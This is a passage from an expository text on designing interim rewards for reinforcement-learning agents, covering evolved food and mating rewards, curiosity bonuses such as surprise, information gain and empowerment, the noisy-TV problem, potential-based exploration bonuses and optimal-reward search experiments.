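In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let interim rewards evolve in a population with no fitness score. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a flat, walled world and eat food by touching it. Each piece of food provides 1 unit of energy. The agents burn energy constantly, and burn more when they move hard. The less energy an agent has, the more likely it is to die and the less likely it is to reproduce. A parent reproduces alone, gives its child 40% of its energy and passes on two numbers, the reward for each piece of food and the reward for effort, with small random changes. Both rewards stay fixed for life. The child inherits no behaviour and has to use these rewards to learn how to move and find food.

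All the reward weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all the food rewards were positive in each of five runs, and most were above 4. The reward for effort was slightly negative in three runs, as expected if penalizing effort helps save energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that enjoying effort gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food, although it wastes energy later.

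Food rewards hardly evolved when food was easy to find. In a world with the same food supply but three-quarters of the area, agents ate 4.5 times as much per step, and their food rewards stayed small. When all the food was near the centre, almost no rewards evolved. An agent that finds enough food by accident will survive whether or not it likes food, so selection for food rewards is weak. When the food moved from corner to corner, strong food rewards evolved again, and the reward for effort was mostly negative in all five runs.

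Rewards for a poor food, worth 0.2 units of energy, ranged from negative to positive. Rewards for a poison were positive in most runs, even though each piece reduced the agent's energy by 0.4 or 0.6 units (the paper gives both figures). Normal food had a larger reward and was about three times as plentiful as the poison. Selection against liking the poison was probably too weak to overcome random mutation. A designer who relies on selection should therefore expect the most important reward to be roughly right and lesser ones to be unreliable.

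These agents could not have evolved a reward that stops when the need is met. They could sense their own energy and learn to act on it, but a piece of food always earned the same reward, however full they were. A set point for energy would not have helped them much either, because extra energy never harmed them. Testing whether selection produces homeostatic rewards would require rewards that can vary with hunger and a world in which being too fat is dangerous.

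### Rewards that parents revise

Inherited rewards can also fail when the world changes. Bailey (2024; journal version 2025) studied this in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, using simulated animals called Ents, which eat plants, mate and live for at most about 200 seconds. The Ents began with a reward of 0.3 for each kilogram of food, 1 for each birth and −1 for dying early. They also received 0.3 for picking up a coin, although coins were useless and took time and energy to collect.

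With fixed behaviour and fixed rewards, the Ents coped with up to 30 new coins every ten seconds, but at 50 or more they always died out. They spent so long collecting coins that they neglected food and mating. Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins and let the Ents keep learning. They lasted about 50% longer but still died out, because they were still learning to collect the same rewards.

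The remedy was to let mothers adjust the rewards they passed on. Each Ent inherits a weight for every type of reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it will have earned by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its total with the expectation. If it earned more than expected from coins, its child gets a slightly higher coin weight and a higher expectation, and if it earned less, the child gets lower ones. Only the penalty for pain and early death stays fixed.

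This rule by itself would make a family of keen coin collectors even keener. It still helps, because keen collectors have fewer young, so most new Ents come from mothers that collected fewer coins than expected. The average coin weight fell from 0.3 towards zero, and the population survived a supply of more than 250 coins every ten seconds. When the Ents' bodies could also evolve, the population grew if the coin supply rose slowly but died out if the supply rose fast.

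Bailey also replaced the coins with "vitamins" that provided energy and made reproduction more likely. Their weight rose to the maximum of 1, and the weight for ordinary food fell as the Ents came to live on vitamins. When the objects were poisonous, their weight dropped almost to zero, whereas most of Kanagawa and Doya's populations continued to find poison rewarding. Bailey's strong poison was far more harmful, taking twice the energy a newborn starts with and cutting the chance of reproducing by 90%. Ent mothers also adjusted the weights using their own experience, while Kanagawa and Doya's agents depended on random mutation. Neither study shows which difference mattered more.

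The coin challenge consisted of only twelve runs across six conditions and their controls. It also tracked a population's needs over generations rather than an individual's hunger. A hungry Ent and a well-fed one get the same reward for a kilogram of food. An Ent can't eat endlessly because its stomach has to empty before it can eat again.

### Robots that have to mate

Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates. Mating has no obvious set point, and Keramati and Gutkin note that parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodily stability for their young. Simulations of mating have used simpler rewards.

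In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2007; journal version 2011), Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya developed a method in which robots can reproduce only by meeting and exchanging their genes, which are lists of numbers. The chance that a robot produces offspring from a mating depends on its energy at the time. Food therefore helps a robot reproduce both by keeping it alive and by making each mating more likely to produce offspring. They tested the results on two real robots.

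In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) used the method to study how robots divide their time between food and mates. Four simulated robots share a square arena, 2.5 metres wide, with 4 to 16 energy sources. Two robots mate by facing each other at close range and exchanging genes over an infrared link. Each lifetime lasts 288 seconds. A robot gets a reward of 1 for each energy source it captures and 1 for each successful mating, whether or not the mating produces offspring. It learns to forage, wait and mate from scratch, helped by inherited potential-based rewards. Robots that completed a mating a quarter of a second faster had about one more offspring per lifetime.

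A small inherited network, rather than the reward, decides when the robot looks for food and when it looks for a mate, based on the robot's energy and its distance from food and other robots. After mating, the robot cannot try again until it has captured an energy source or a set time has passed, much as a full stomach temporarily stops an animal from eating.

Two strategies evolved, and they differ when a robot can see both food and the back of another robot. Foragers always go for the food and mate only if another robot happens to face them. Trackers with enough energy follow the other robot and wait for it to turn round. Of 70 populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 consisted mainly of trackers, and 9 were mixed. Mixed populations produced the most offspring at four of the seven food densities.

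Elfwing and Doya varied the mix of robots in one population and counted the offspring. When every robot put food first, each mated about 10 times in its life, at 81% of full energy on average. When all were trackers, each mated about 13 times, at a slightly lower 77%. Multiplying the number of matings by the sum of the two partners' energy levels gives 10 × 1.62, or about 16, for the first group and 13 × 1.54, or about 20, for the second. These results match the average numbers of offspring they measured.

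But a food-first robot among trackers also did well, because the trackers did the waiting. The two strategies produced equal numbers of offspring when about a quarter of the robots, or one in each group of four, put food first. Food-first robots had more offspring than trackers when they were rarer than that, and fewer when they were more common.

### Why mating is harder to reward than food

The robots show how much the value of mating depends on others. A designer could not choose the best strategy for one robot without knowing what the other three would do. Animals compete for food too, but mating also requires a partner that is willing and facing the right way.

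Mating is also rare, so an animal gets few chances to learn from it. The robots mated 10 to 13 times in a lifetime of 1,200 steps. Many animals get far fewer chances, and the forager in the valley might have only one season. A built-in reward for getting close to a mate is therefore more useful than one for mating alone, just as a reward for each correct choice helped the forager find the hollow tree.

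The drawbacks of mating are harder to build into a reward than those of eating. The trackers in the mixed population spent 21.5% of their lives waiting, and a robot that mates with little energy produces few offspring. Suppose one robot mates 13 times at 40% energy and another mates 11 times at 90%, both with partners at 80%. The first gets the larger mating reward, but by the same calculation as before, it has about 16 offspring and the second has about 19. The reward for mating should therefore rise with stored energy, as the reward for food falls. Elfwing and Doya's robots achieved something similar through the inherited network, which let a typical tracker wait for mates only above about 40% of full energy. In Bailey's world, both parents got the same reward for a birth, although only the mother used energy for it.

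Most of the benefit of mating comes much later. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward of 1 for young that survive a year is worth about 0.03 on the day of mating. A designer can avoid the delay by rewarding mating or birth, but more matings or births do not always lead to more descendants. *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* gives examples in which animals have more descendants by breeding later or by caring for the young they already have. Suppose a forager can have four young now, each with a 25% chance of reaching adulthood, or wait a season and have three, each with a 60% chance. If it is sure to survive the wait, waiting gives it an average of 1.8 adult offspring instead of 1, but a reward for each birth favours breeding now.

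Borgstede defines the value of an activity as the change in expected fitness from spending slightly more time on it. Food intake and the number of matings are only proxies for fitness by this standard. The definition gives the designer a target but no way to measure it within an animal's life.

There is little experimental evidence on how large a reward for mating should be. Elfwing and Doya fixed the mating reward at 1 and let the choice between food and mates evolve separately. Bailey's reward for births could change, but it started at its maximum, so the simulation could not show whether a larger one would have worked better. Neither study compared a reward for mating with one for births or for surviving young. That comparison would need lifetimes long enough for parents to care for their offspring, and neither the robots nor the Ents provide such care.

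## Rewarding exploration

A reward for exploration leads an agent to find out what is useful in its own surroundings, whereas rewards for food and mating direct it towards things its designer already knows to be useful. Of the interim rewards, the one for exploration is most closely tied to missing causal knowledge, because the agent earns it by acquiring the causal model it lacks.

The forager that had searched 200 bushes could not tell whether calling the birds would bring berries, because it had never called. A reward for trying new things would have led it to call in autumn, when it had energy to spare for a failed search, instead of on its last day of energy. Once it knew what a call does, it would have had no reason to keep experimenting, so a good reward for exploration shrinks as the agent's model improves. Some proposed rewards do shrink, but others continue forever for events that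 no agent could learn to predict.

### Curiosity in animals

Barto describes experiments in which, under certain conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle. The monkeys worked on it for many hours, without food or water as a reward, until they could unlatch it without a mistake. People also take risks out of curiosity. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick.

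Barto gives two reasons to doubt that animals learn to value exploration because it leads to food, as the forager learned to value the stream. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have connected exploring with food often enough to learn to value it. The chance to explore also keeps its appeal when it stops leading to other rewards, unlike a secondary reward.

A 1957 experiment suggests that what animals find interesting changes as they learn. William Dember and colleagues put rats in a runway shaped like a figure eight. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look almost constant to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which seem to keep changing. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, and few switched the other way. The experimenters proposed that animals prefer things slightly more complex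 than they are used to, and that experience makes things seem simpler.

### Four ways to measure exploration

These experiments show that exploring is rewarding, but a designer also needs a formula for how much reward to give. Four kinds of formula are common, and the versions here follow Gruaz and colleagues. Logarithms are to base 2, so the rewards are in bits.

**Visit counts.** The agent earns more for reaching a state it has rarely visited:

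reward = −log p(s), where p(s) = (visits to s + 1/N) / (all visits + 1)

N is the number of states. If the forager has made 100 visits among ten places, going to a place it has visited 50 times earns about 1 bit, and going to one it has visited once earns about 6.5. This reward takes no account of actions, so it does not directly encourage the forager to try a new call at a familiar bush. (A related reward depends on how long ago the agent last did something.)

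**Prediction error.** The agent earns more when the result of an action is one it did not expect:

reward = −log P̂(s′ | s, a), where P̂(s′ | s, a) = (times a in s led to s′ + 1/N) / (times it took a in s + 1)

P̂ is the agent's estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. This version is called surprise. Programs that learn from pictures often use the distance between the predicted and real pictures instead.

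**Information gain.** The agent earns more when a result changes its model:

reward = Σ P̂_old × log(P̂_old / P̂_new)

The sum runs over all possible next states and compares the agent's estimates before and after the latest result. It is zero if the result didn't change the estimates.

**Influence.** The agent earns more in states where its choice of action makes a large and predictable difference to what happens next. The usual name for this quantity is empowerment:

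empowerment(s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

H is entropy, the average surprise. The bracketed term is the uncertainty about the next state before the agent chooses an action, minus the uncertainty that remains after it has chosen. The maximum is over all ways of choosing. At a fork where four paths reliably lead to four different places, the forager has 2 bits of empowerment. If each path leads to the intended place only 70% of the time, and to each of the others 10% of the time, empowerment falls to 0.64 bits. If every path leads to a random place, it is zero.

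### The noisy TV

Suppose the valley has a whirlpool that throws leaves out to the left or right at random, and a hollow log that always has a beetle in it. The forager starts out knowing nothing about either, and each has two possible outcomes. The table shows the reward for one more look at each, assuming that half the leaves so far have gone each way.

| Looks so far | Surprise, whirlpool | Surprise, log | Information gain, whirlpool | Information gain, log |
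|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.00007 | less than 0.000001 |

A forager rewarded for surprise earns 1 bit per look at the whirlpool forever, because watching never makes the next leaf predictable. With γ = 0.99, those bits have a discounted total of 100, compared with 1 for surviving the winter. A forager rewarded for information gain soon earns almost nothing there, because its estimate stays near 50% and each leaf changes it less than the one before. But it still watches the random whirlpool for longer than it watches the log. After ten looks, the whirlpool's reward is about 20 times the log's.

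An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching something it can never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television that switches channels at random. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reproduced it with a row of eight cells. The agent starts at one end, and the only real reward is at the other. In the second and third cells, it can also "watch TV", which moves it at random to one of those two cells. Its model predicts the wrong cell half the time, however long it watches. When the reward for prediction error averaged 1 or more per step of watching, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and earned almost no real reward.

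A forager rewarded for visiting states it has rarely visited does not get trapped by the whirlpool if it treats the whirlpool as one or two states. If it counted every pattern of leaves as a separate state, the whirlpool would always seem new. A reward for influence is zero there because nothing the forager does affects the leaves.

### What happened after the Atari results

Rewards for rare states and prediction errors became popular between 2016 and 2018 through Atari games in which points are hard to find. Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced a reward called Curiosity in 2017. Their program predicts only the features of the picture that its own actions can influence, which removes some distractions. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell explain that the program is still vulnerable to a television that shows a random picture whenever it presses a button.

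In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues proposed rewarding a program for how unfamiliar the current picture is, instead of how hard the next one is to predict. The reward for watching a television with a few channels then fades as the pictures become familiar, but a television with an endless supply of new pictures keeps producing reward. The program can also neglect a new connection between two places that both look familiar.

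*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes reliable exploration near unpredictable distractions as an open problem. It proposes rewarding learning progress, the improvement in the agent's predictions, so that an event no agent can learn to predict produces no reward.

Information gain should solve the problem too, but it can fail when a program has to learn its own description of the world. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested it with Dreamer, a program that learns a compressed model from pictures. When rewarded for information gain in worlds where walls moved at random, the program concentrated on the walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that the reward does not distinguish uncertainty that learning can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot.

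Their formula helps explain why, because it measures how much a new picture changes the program's belief about its current surroundings, not how much it changes the model. A wall that has just moved at random always changes that belief, even after the model has learned that walls move at random, so the program was in effect being rewarded for surprise.

Programs with these rewards also explore less well than people. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and programs in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal. The programs trained for a million steps with a reward for either visiting varied states or gaining information. On average, adults did better than both kinds of program on all five measures of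 exploration.

The human players who achieved more had visited more varied states and had more influence over the game, but information gain was not reliably correlated with achievement. A player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. The influence score was based on effects each player had already produced, so a skilled player would score highly whatever their motive. The results therefore do not show that people explore in order to gain influence.

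### Which reward serves which aim

Different kinds of exploration call for different rewards. *Merits of Curiosity* compares six rewards in simulated worlds of 100 states, made up of rooms joined by corridors. Four are the rewards described above, with surprise as the version of prediction error, and the other two are less common. In the main comparison, each world has four rooms of 16 states, some of which have special properties. A "sink" room has 50 extra one-way routes leading into it, so agents keep ending up there. A "source" room has 50 extra routes leading out. In a "stochastic" room, actions have random results.

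The agents begin with no knowledge, build a model by counting the results of their actions, and use it to plan. Gruaz and colleagues ran each type of agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each kind, and later tested 135 variants. They scored the agents on three aims, then placed a real reward in the world to check whether each aim mattered in practice.

| Aim | Reward that served it best on average | When it helps to find a real reward |
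|---|---|---|
| Visit every state | Information gain | The reward is there from the start |
| Build an accurate model | Information gain | The reward appears later and the agent learns where it is |
| Visit all states equally often | Visit counts | The reward appears later without notice |

The ranking of rewards depended heavily on the world. In worlds with a sink, agents rewarded for visit counts discovered states fastest. Agents rewarded for surprise or information gain were slower because they tried every action, and many actions led back to the sink. Visit counts were among the best rewards for discovering states and building a model when the world was a single long path, but among the worst when the path branched like a tree, because an agent drawn to rarely visited states can pass a side branch without trying it.

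Agents rewarded for surprise spent much of their time in the stochastic room. Those rewarded for information gain explored well, then began to act at random because there was no reward left to earn.

Influence was a poor reward in every kind of world. An agent that has never acted in a state assumes that every action there is equally likely to lead anywhere, so it estimates its influence there as zero and stays where it is. The problem is the estimate, since the same agents sought out the source room when the researchers gave them a perfect model. Rewarding influence is therefore most useful for agents that already know a good deal.

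An equal mix of visit counts and information gain came close to the best score on all three aims and in almost every world, so a designer who does not know what the world is like could reasonably start with it. But the agents had perfect memory and planned efficiently, none of the worlds contained anything fatal, and Gruaz and colleagues tuned how randomly the agents acted for each combination of reward, aim and kind of world.

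### Exploring where mistakes are fatal

Mantiuk and colleagues did test agents in a world where mistakes can be fatal. Their grid has lava, which kills the agent, and ice, where the agent cannot control its direction. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slid into the lava. This fits the whirlpool example, in which random events keep earning information gain after predictable ones have stopped. An agent rewarded for influence never died, but it stayed at the start.

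Adding the two rewards worked better than using either alone. The agent explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death than agents with only one reward. The benefit was smaller for Dreamer, which had to learn from images.

The forager cannot rely on this combination to keep it alive. The agent avoided the ice only after learning that it had no control there, and it could restart each time it died while learning this. The forager cannot restart, so its inborn fear of the hawk's shadow has to outweigh its curiosity about open ground.

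### Recognising one's own effects

An agent seeking influence has to separate the effects of its actions from everything else that happens. *From Kicking to Causality* (Xu and Triesch, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated infant lying under a toy mobile. The mobile hangs free for the first 500 steps, is tied to one of the infant's limbs by an invisible rope for the next 1,500, and hangs free again for the last 500. At each step the infant decides which of its 12 movable joints to move.

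The simplest rewards in the study depend on how far the mobile moves or how much the view changes. With either reward, the infant learned to move the correct limb when nothing else disturbed the mobile. The researchers then applied a constantly changing random force of 40 newtons to the mobile, so it moved a lot whether or not the infant kicked. Under these conditions, infants with either reward failed to learn which limb to move.

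The Causal Action Influence Score compares what the infant sees after a particular action with what it sees in general:

score(a) = W( p(h | a), p(h) )

Here h is a compressed description of the view, p(h | a) is its distribution after action a, and p(h) is its distribution over all the infant's actions. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one distribution's values must move to turn it into the other. For a single measurement, such as the mobile's height, W is the average gap between matching percentiles.

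Suppose the random force moves the mobile 10 cm in a random direction, and a kick also pulls it 2 cm down. The kick raises the typical distance moved from 10 cm to only about 10.2 cm, which is easy to miss. But it also lowers the whole distribution of heights by 2 cm, which an infant can detect with enough observations despite the random force. If the infant kicks half the time, half of p(h) comes from kicks, so the score for a kick is 1 cm.

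In the noisy condition, only infants rewarded with this score learned to move the attached limb. When Xu and Triesch added a reward for surprise, the infant also became briefly more likely to kick after the rope was gone, which psychologists call an extinction burst. The infant needed a good prediction of a kick's effect before the mobile's failure to respond could surprise it.

An action's score falls as the infant chooses it more often, because the action becomes the normal case. In the example, if the infant kicks 90% of the time, the score for a kick drops to 0.2 cm, while the score for lying still rises to 1.8 cm. The simulated infant always chose partly at random, which helped keep it from this extreme.

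The score is also less causal than its name suggests. It uses p(h | a), a record of what has tended to follow an action, which reveals the action's effect only if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Xu and Triesch say that the score infers causes while the simpler rewards detect only correlations, but their experiment did not test the score with such an influence present, because the random force did not affect the infant's kicks. If the infant tended to kick when a breeze was already moving the mobile, kicking could earn a high score without having any effect. The agent can avoid this mistake by sometimes choosing its actions at random, so that no outside event determines them.

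### Bonuses as corrections

None of these rewards depends on whether the knowledge is useful. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell start instead from what information is worth to an agent that plans perfectly. They treat the agent's experience as part of its state, so a forager at the stream that has looked behind the ridge is in a different state from one that has not. (The technical name for this kind of problem is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP.) Let V(s, h) be the best total reward that the agent can expect from place s with experience h, and let h₀ be no experience. Then

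V(s, h) = [ V(s, h) − V(s, h₀) ] + V(s, h₀)

The bracketed term is the value of information, or how much the agent's experience improves its prospects. The last term is the value of opportunity, or what the place would be worth to a newcomer. Watching the whirlpool adds to the forager's experience but doesn't improve its prospects, so the information has no value. Finding that a thicket is empty is valuable because the forager can then search elsewhere.

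One example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. There is a 10% chance that eating from a nearby bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. Each move between the plants gives a reward of −5, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

- Staying on the weed is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420.
- Moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth about 280 on average.
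- Moving to the bush, tasting it and returning if it has no food is worth about 600.

A perfect planner tries the bush. But many learning programs compare only fixed policies, as if they would never learn anything more. Such a program compares 420 for the weed with 280 for the bush and stays on the weed for life, even if it has all the probabilities. It undervalues the trip to the bush by 320, but a one-time exploration bonus of just over 140 is enough to change its decision. As in the gap theory of utility, the bonus does not have to equal the whole error.

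The right bonus also depends on how long the agent expects to live. If γ is 0.8, which fits a caterpillar that expects to last five steps, staying is worth 105 and trying the bush only about 101. Any bonus that sent the caterpillar to the bush would then lead it to the worse choice. For the same reason, the forager should become less curious as winter nears its end.

On this view, a bonus misleads the agent when it is a poor guide to the value of information. Information gain works well if everything in the world is worth knowing, but it could keep a forager studying pebbles instead of looking for food. A penalty for surprise suits a driverless car among erratic drivers, but in a safe world it can leave an agent staring at a blank wall because nothing there will surprise it.

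### Limiting the harm

The theorem about potentials has a version for exploration. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell let the potential φ depend on everything the agent has experienced, and define the bonus as

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where h is the agent's experience before the latest step and h′ is its experience after it. They prove that a bonus of this form never changes which way of learning is best over a whole lifetime, and that any other form changes it in some worlds.

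If the agent plans only k steps ahead, the bonus can affect its choices, but its loss compared with the best possible learner is at most

2γᵏ ( φ_max + R_max × γ/(1 − γ) )

where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the real reward. Suppose γ is 0.95, the potential never exceeds 10 and each real reward is between 0 and 1. Planning 90 steps ahead limits the loss to about 0.6. With 20 steps the limit is about 21, which guarantees nothing because the real rewards cannot add up to more than 20.

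These results concern an agent that chooses the best way to learn. Most agents only look for the best policy in the current task, and a potential based on experience can still mislead them. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, its increases eventually become small. The bonuses in an episode depend on those increases, so after enough training, any policy that earns the most reward with the bonuses is almost the best policy without them.

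The number of different things the agent has tried is a potential of this kind. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell tested it with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, and γ = 0.9. After 30 levers, trying a new one earns a bonus of 0.9 × 31 − 30 = −2.1, while repeating an old one earns 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3. The bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher, which encourages exploration but is too small to draw the agent away from the lever that gives 10. The agent with this bonus tried more levers than an agent without it and still settled on the right lever. An agent rewarded for varying its actions kept leaving the right lever to pull others.

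The second test used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A bonus for being far from the bottom eventually taught the program to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the car's current distance from the bottom as an ordinary potential avoided this problem but did not help. The potential that worked best was the greatest distance reached so far, slightly smoothed, which does not fall when the car rolls back. With it, the program learned to reach the goal sooner.

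They also rebuilt the Curiosity reward for the row of eight cells. One part of the new reward is an ordinary potential based on how unfamiliar each cell is. The other depends on the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed list of moves. Watching TV cannot raise either part for long. In 20 training runs, the agent found the real reward faster than it did without a bonus, and it did not get stuck watching the TV.

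The guarantee does not limit how long the harm lasts, and the forager has only 90 days. Its proof also assumes that every episode has the same length, so early death needs special treatment. Suppose the forager's potential is 10 on day 30 and γ is 0.99. If it learns nothing new, it receives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 each day. Dying would avoid discounted penalties of about 4.5, more than the reward of 1 for surviving. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell prevent this by adding up the bonuses for the missing steps and applying them when the episode ends. For a forager that lives only once, the designer can instead set the potential to zero in both end states, as with an ordinary potential.

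## Finding interim rewards by search, and revising them

A designer who cannot work out the right interim rewards by reasoning can try many reward functions and keep the one whose agents do best. The designer doesn't need a theory of what the agent gets wrong, because the agent's mistakes lower its score. But the search requires many trial lifetimes and a way to score each one by the terminal goal.

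### The optimal reward framework

In 2009 Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. The designer starts with a particular learner A, a set R of reward functions to choose from, a probability distribution P over the worlds the agent might live in, and a fitness function F. The optimal reward function is

r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{w ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩} [ F(h) ]

E stands for an average, and "argmax" means the r with the largest average. To evaluate one r, the designer draws a world w, lets the learner live there with r as its reward, and records everything that happens as the history h. F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. The designer averages F(h) over many worlds and lifetimes, then does the same for the next r.

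The search for a policy therefore runs inside the search for a reward. During its life, the agent looks for a policy that earns a lot of r, without learning from F. Between lives, the designer looks for an r that leads to a high F. The formula includes the learner A, so two learners in the same valley may need different rewards.

If R includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward's average fitness is at least as high as the copy's. But the optimal reward may do badly in some worlds. For example, a reward that scores 100 in nine worlds out of ten and 0 in the tenth averages 90, so it beats one that scores 85 in every world.

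### Two boxes of food

A later paper by Singh and colleagues reports two experiments. In the first, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat right then or the food escapes. The box then stays open, with a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. The boxes are in different corners from one lifetime to the next.

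Each reward function consists of seven numbers, one for each possible combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of these functions under two conditions. In one, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The table shows the best reward function for each condition.

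| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

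When food was available throughout the agent's life, opening a box earned a reward in itself. When food appeared only halfway through, every hungry state carried a penalty, but the penalty was 0.04 smaller if a box was half-open, which also encouraged the agent to open boxes. It spent the first half of its life opening empty ones, so it had already learned the way to them when the food appeared.

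The winning rewards are also higher for eating when both boxes are open. This led the agent to run back and forth between the boxes, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating usually waited beside one box for it to close. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip to the other box takes fewer. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make running back and forth worthwhile, so the experiment shows that a search can find such a strategy, but it doesn't show how often one exists.

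Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they ate less because they did not stop to eat after opening a box.

The search over 3,240 reward functions in the earlier world of food and water, where thirst prevents eating, gave a similar result. Singh and colleagues measured each function's thirst penalty, which is how much less it rewarded being hungry and thirsty than being only hungry. Every function that beat the best copy of fitness penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, and the best was 0.04. When the penalty was too large, agents drank more and ate less.

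In both worlds, part of the benefit came from how the reward affected exploration and did not depend on boxes or water. Even among rewards that depended only on eating, a small penalty for being hungry worked far better than a reward of zero. The penalty made the agents' starting value estimates of about zero too high, which encouraged them to explore. A search will favor any feature of the reward that helps this particular learner score well, including one that only corrects how it explores.

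### An agent trapped by its model

The second experiment concerns an agent with a false model of its world. The agent moves around a grid of nine squares, arranged as three corridors closed at the right-hand end. A worm lies at the closed end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The agent can see a worm only when it is on the same square. Singh and colleagues gave agents different rewards and counted how many worms each agent ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

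| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It built a model by counting what followed each of its actions, and at every step it followed the best plan according to that model. The model included only the agent's position, its hunger and whether there was a worm in its square, but the location of the next worm also depended on where the agent had last eaten.

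Suppose the agent wanders until it finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. The next worm is in one of the other corridors, and none will appear in the top one until the agent has eaten elsewhere. But the agent has recorded that stepping into that square once led to a worm, so it goes back. After nine empty visits, its model's estimate of the chance of a worm there is still 1 in 10, and after 999 it is 1 in 1,000, though the true chance is zero. The model predicts no food anywhere else, because it assumes that an untried action will leave the agent where it is. The agent therefore keeps returning to the same dead end.

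The novelty reward for an action is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in its present state. Repeating an action after two steps earns 0.5, and repeating it after 100 steps earns 0.99. With this reward, the agent searches the corridors systematically, although its model is as wrong as before. It still needs the smaller reward for eating, because otherwise it would eat a worm only when eating was the most novel action.

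This reward never fades, unlike a reward for information gain. That suits an agent that has to keep searching for food and whose model cannot represent where the food will be. A fixed potential over what the agent senses would not have helped, because a potential leaves the best plan unchanged, and the agent was already following the best plan according to its model.

### Compensating for an agent's limits

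Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a reward that differs from the designer's goal can serve that goal better because it makes up for the agent's limits. They tested this in the worm world by letting the agent see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. They searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and for novelty at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

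At depth 0 the agent did not plan, so it moved at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more it could always plan a route to the worm, and rewarding only eating was already optimal. The novelty reward helped at the depths in between, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, for other limits too, interim rewards help most at some intermediate level of ability and stop helping once the agent has no relevant limits. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that an agent with a good causal model and the ability to plan needs only the terminal goal.

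The best form of reward depends on how the agent is limited. In another of their worlds, the agent's position sensor gives the same reading in both squares of a dark room. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward weighted eating at 0.267, a bonus for rarely tried actions at 0.047, and errors in the agent's model at −0.963. With this reward, the agent learned to go the long way round, and it ate 0.090 worms per step instead of 0.014, close to the best possible for an agent that avoids the room.

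Sorg and colleagues used prediction error as a penalty, though other designers use it as a bonus for curiosity. They averaged the errors over time before squaring them, so that errors from randomness mostly cancelled out and consistent mistakes remained.

They then tried this reward in a world where a fan blows the agent away from the worm, which the agent's model also gets wrong. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.081 with the best reward found in that world and 0.034 with a reward only for eating. A reward tied to a limit of the agent may therefore carry over to new worlds better than one tied to a particular place, though two small grids are weak evidence.

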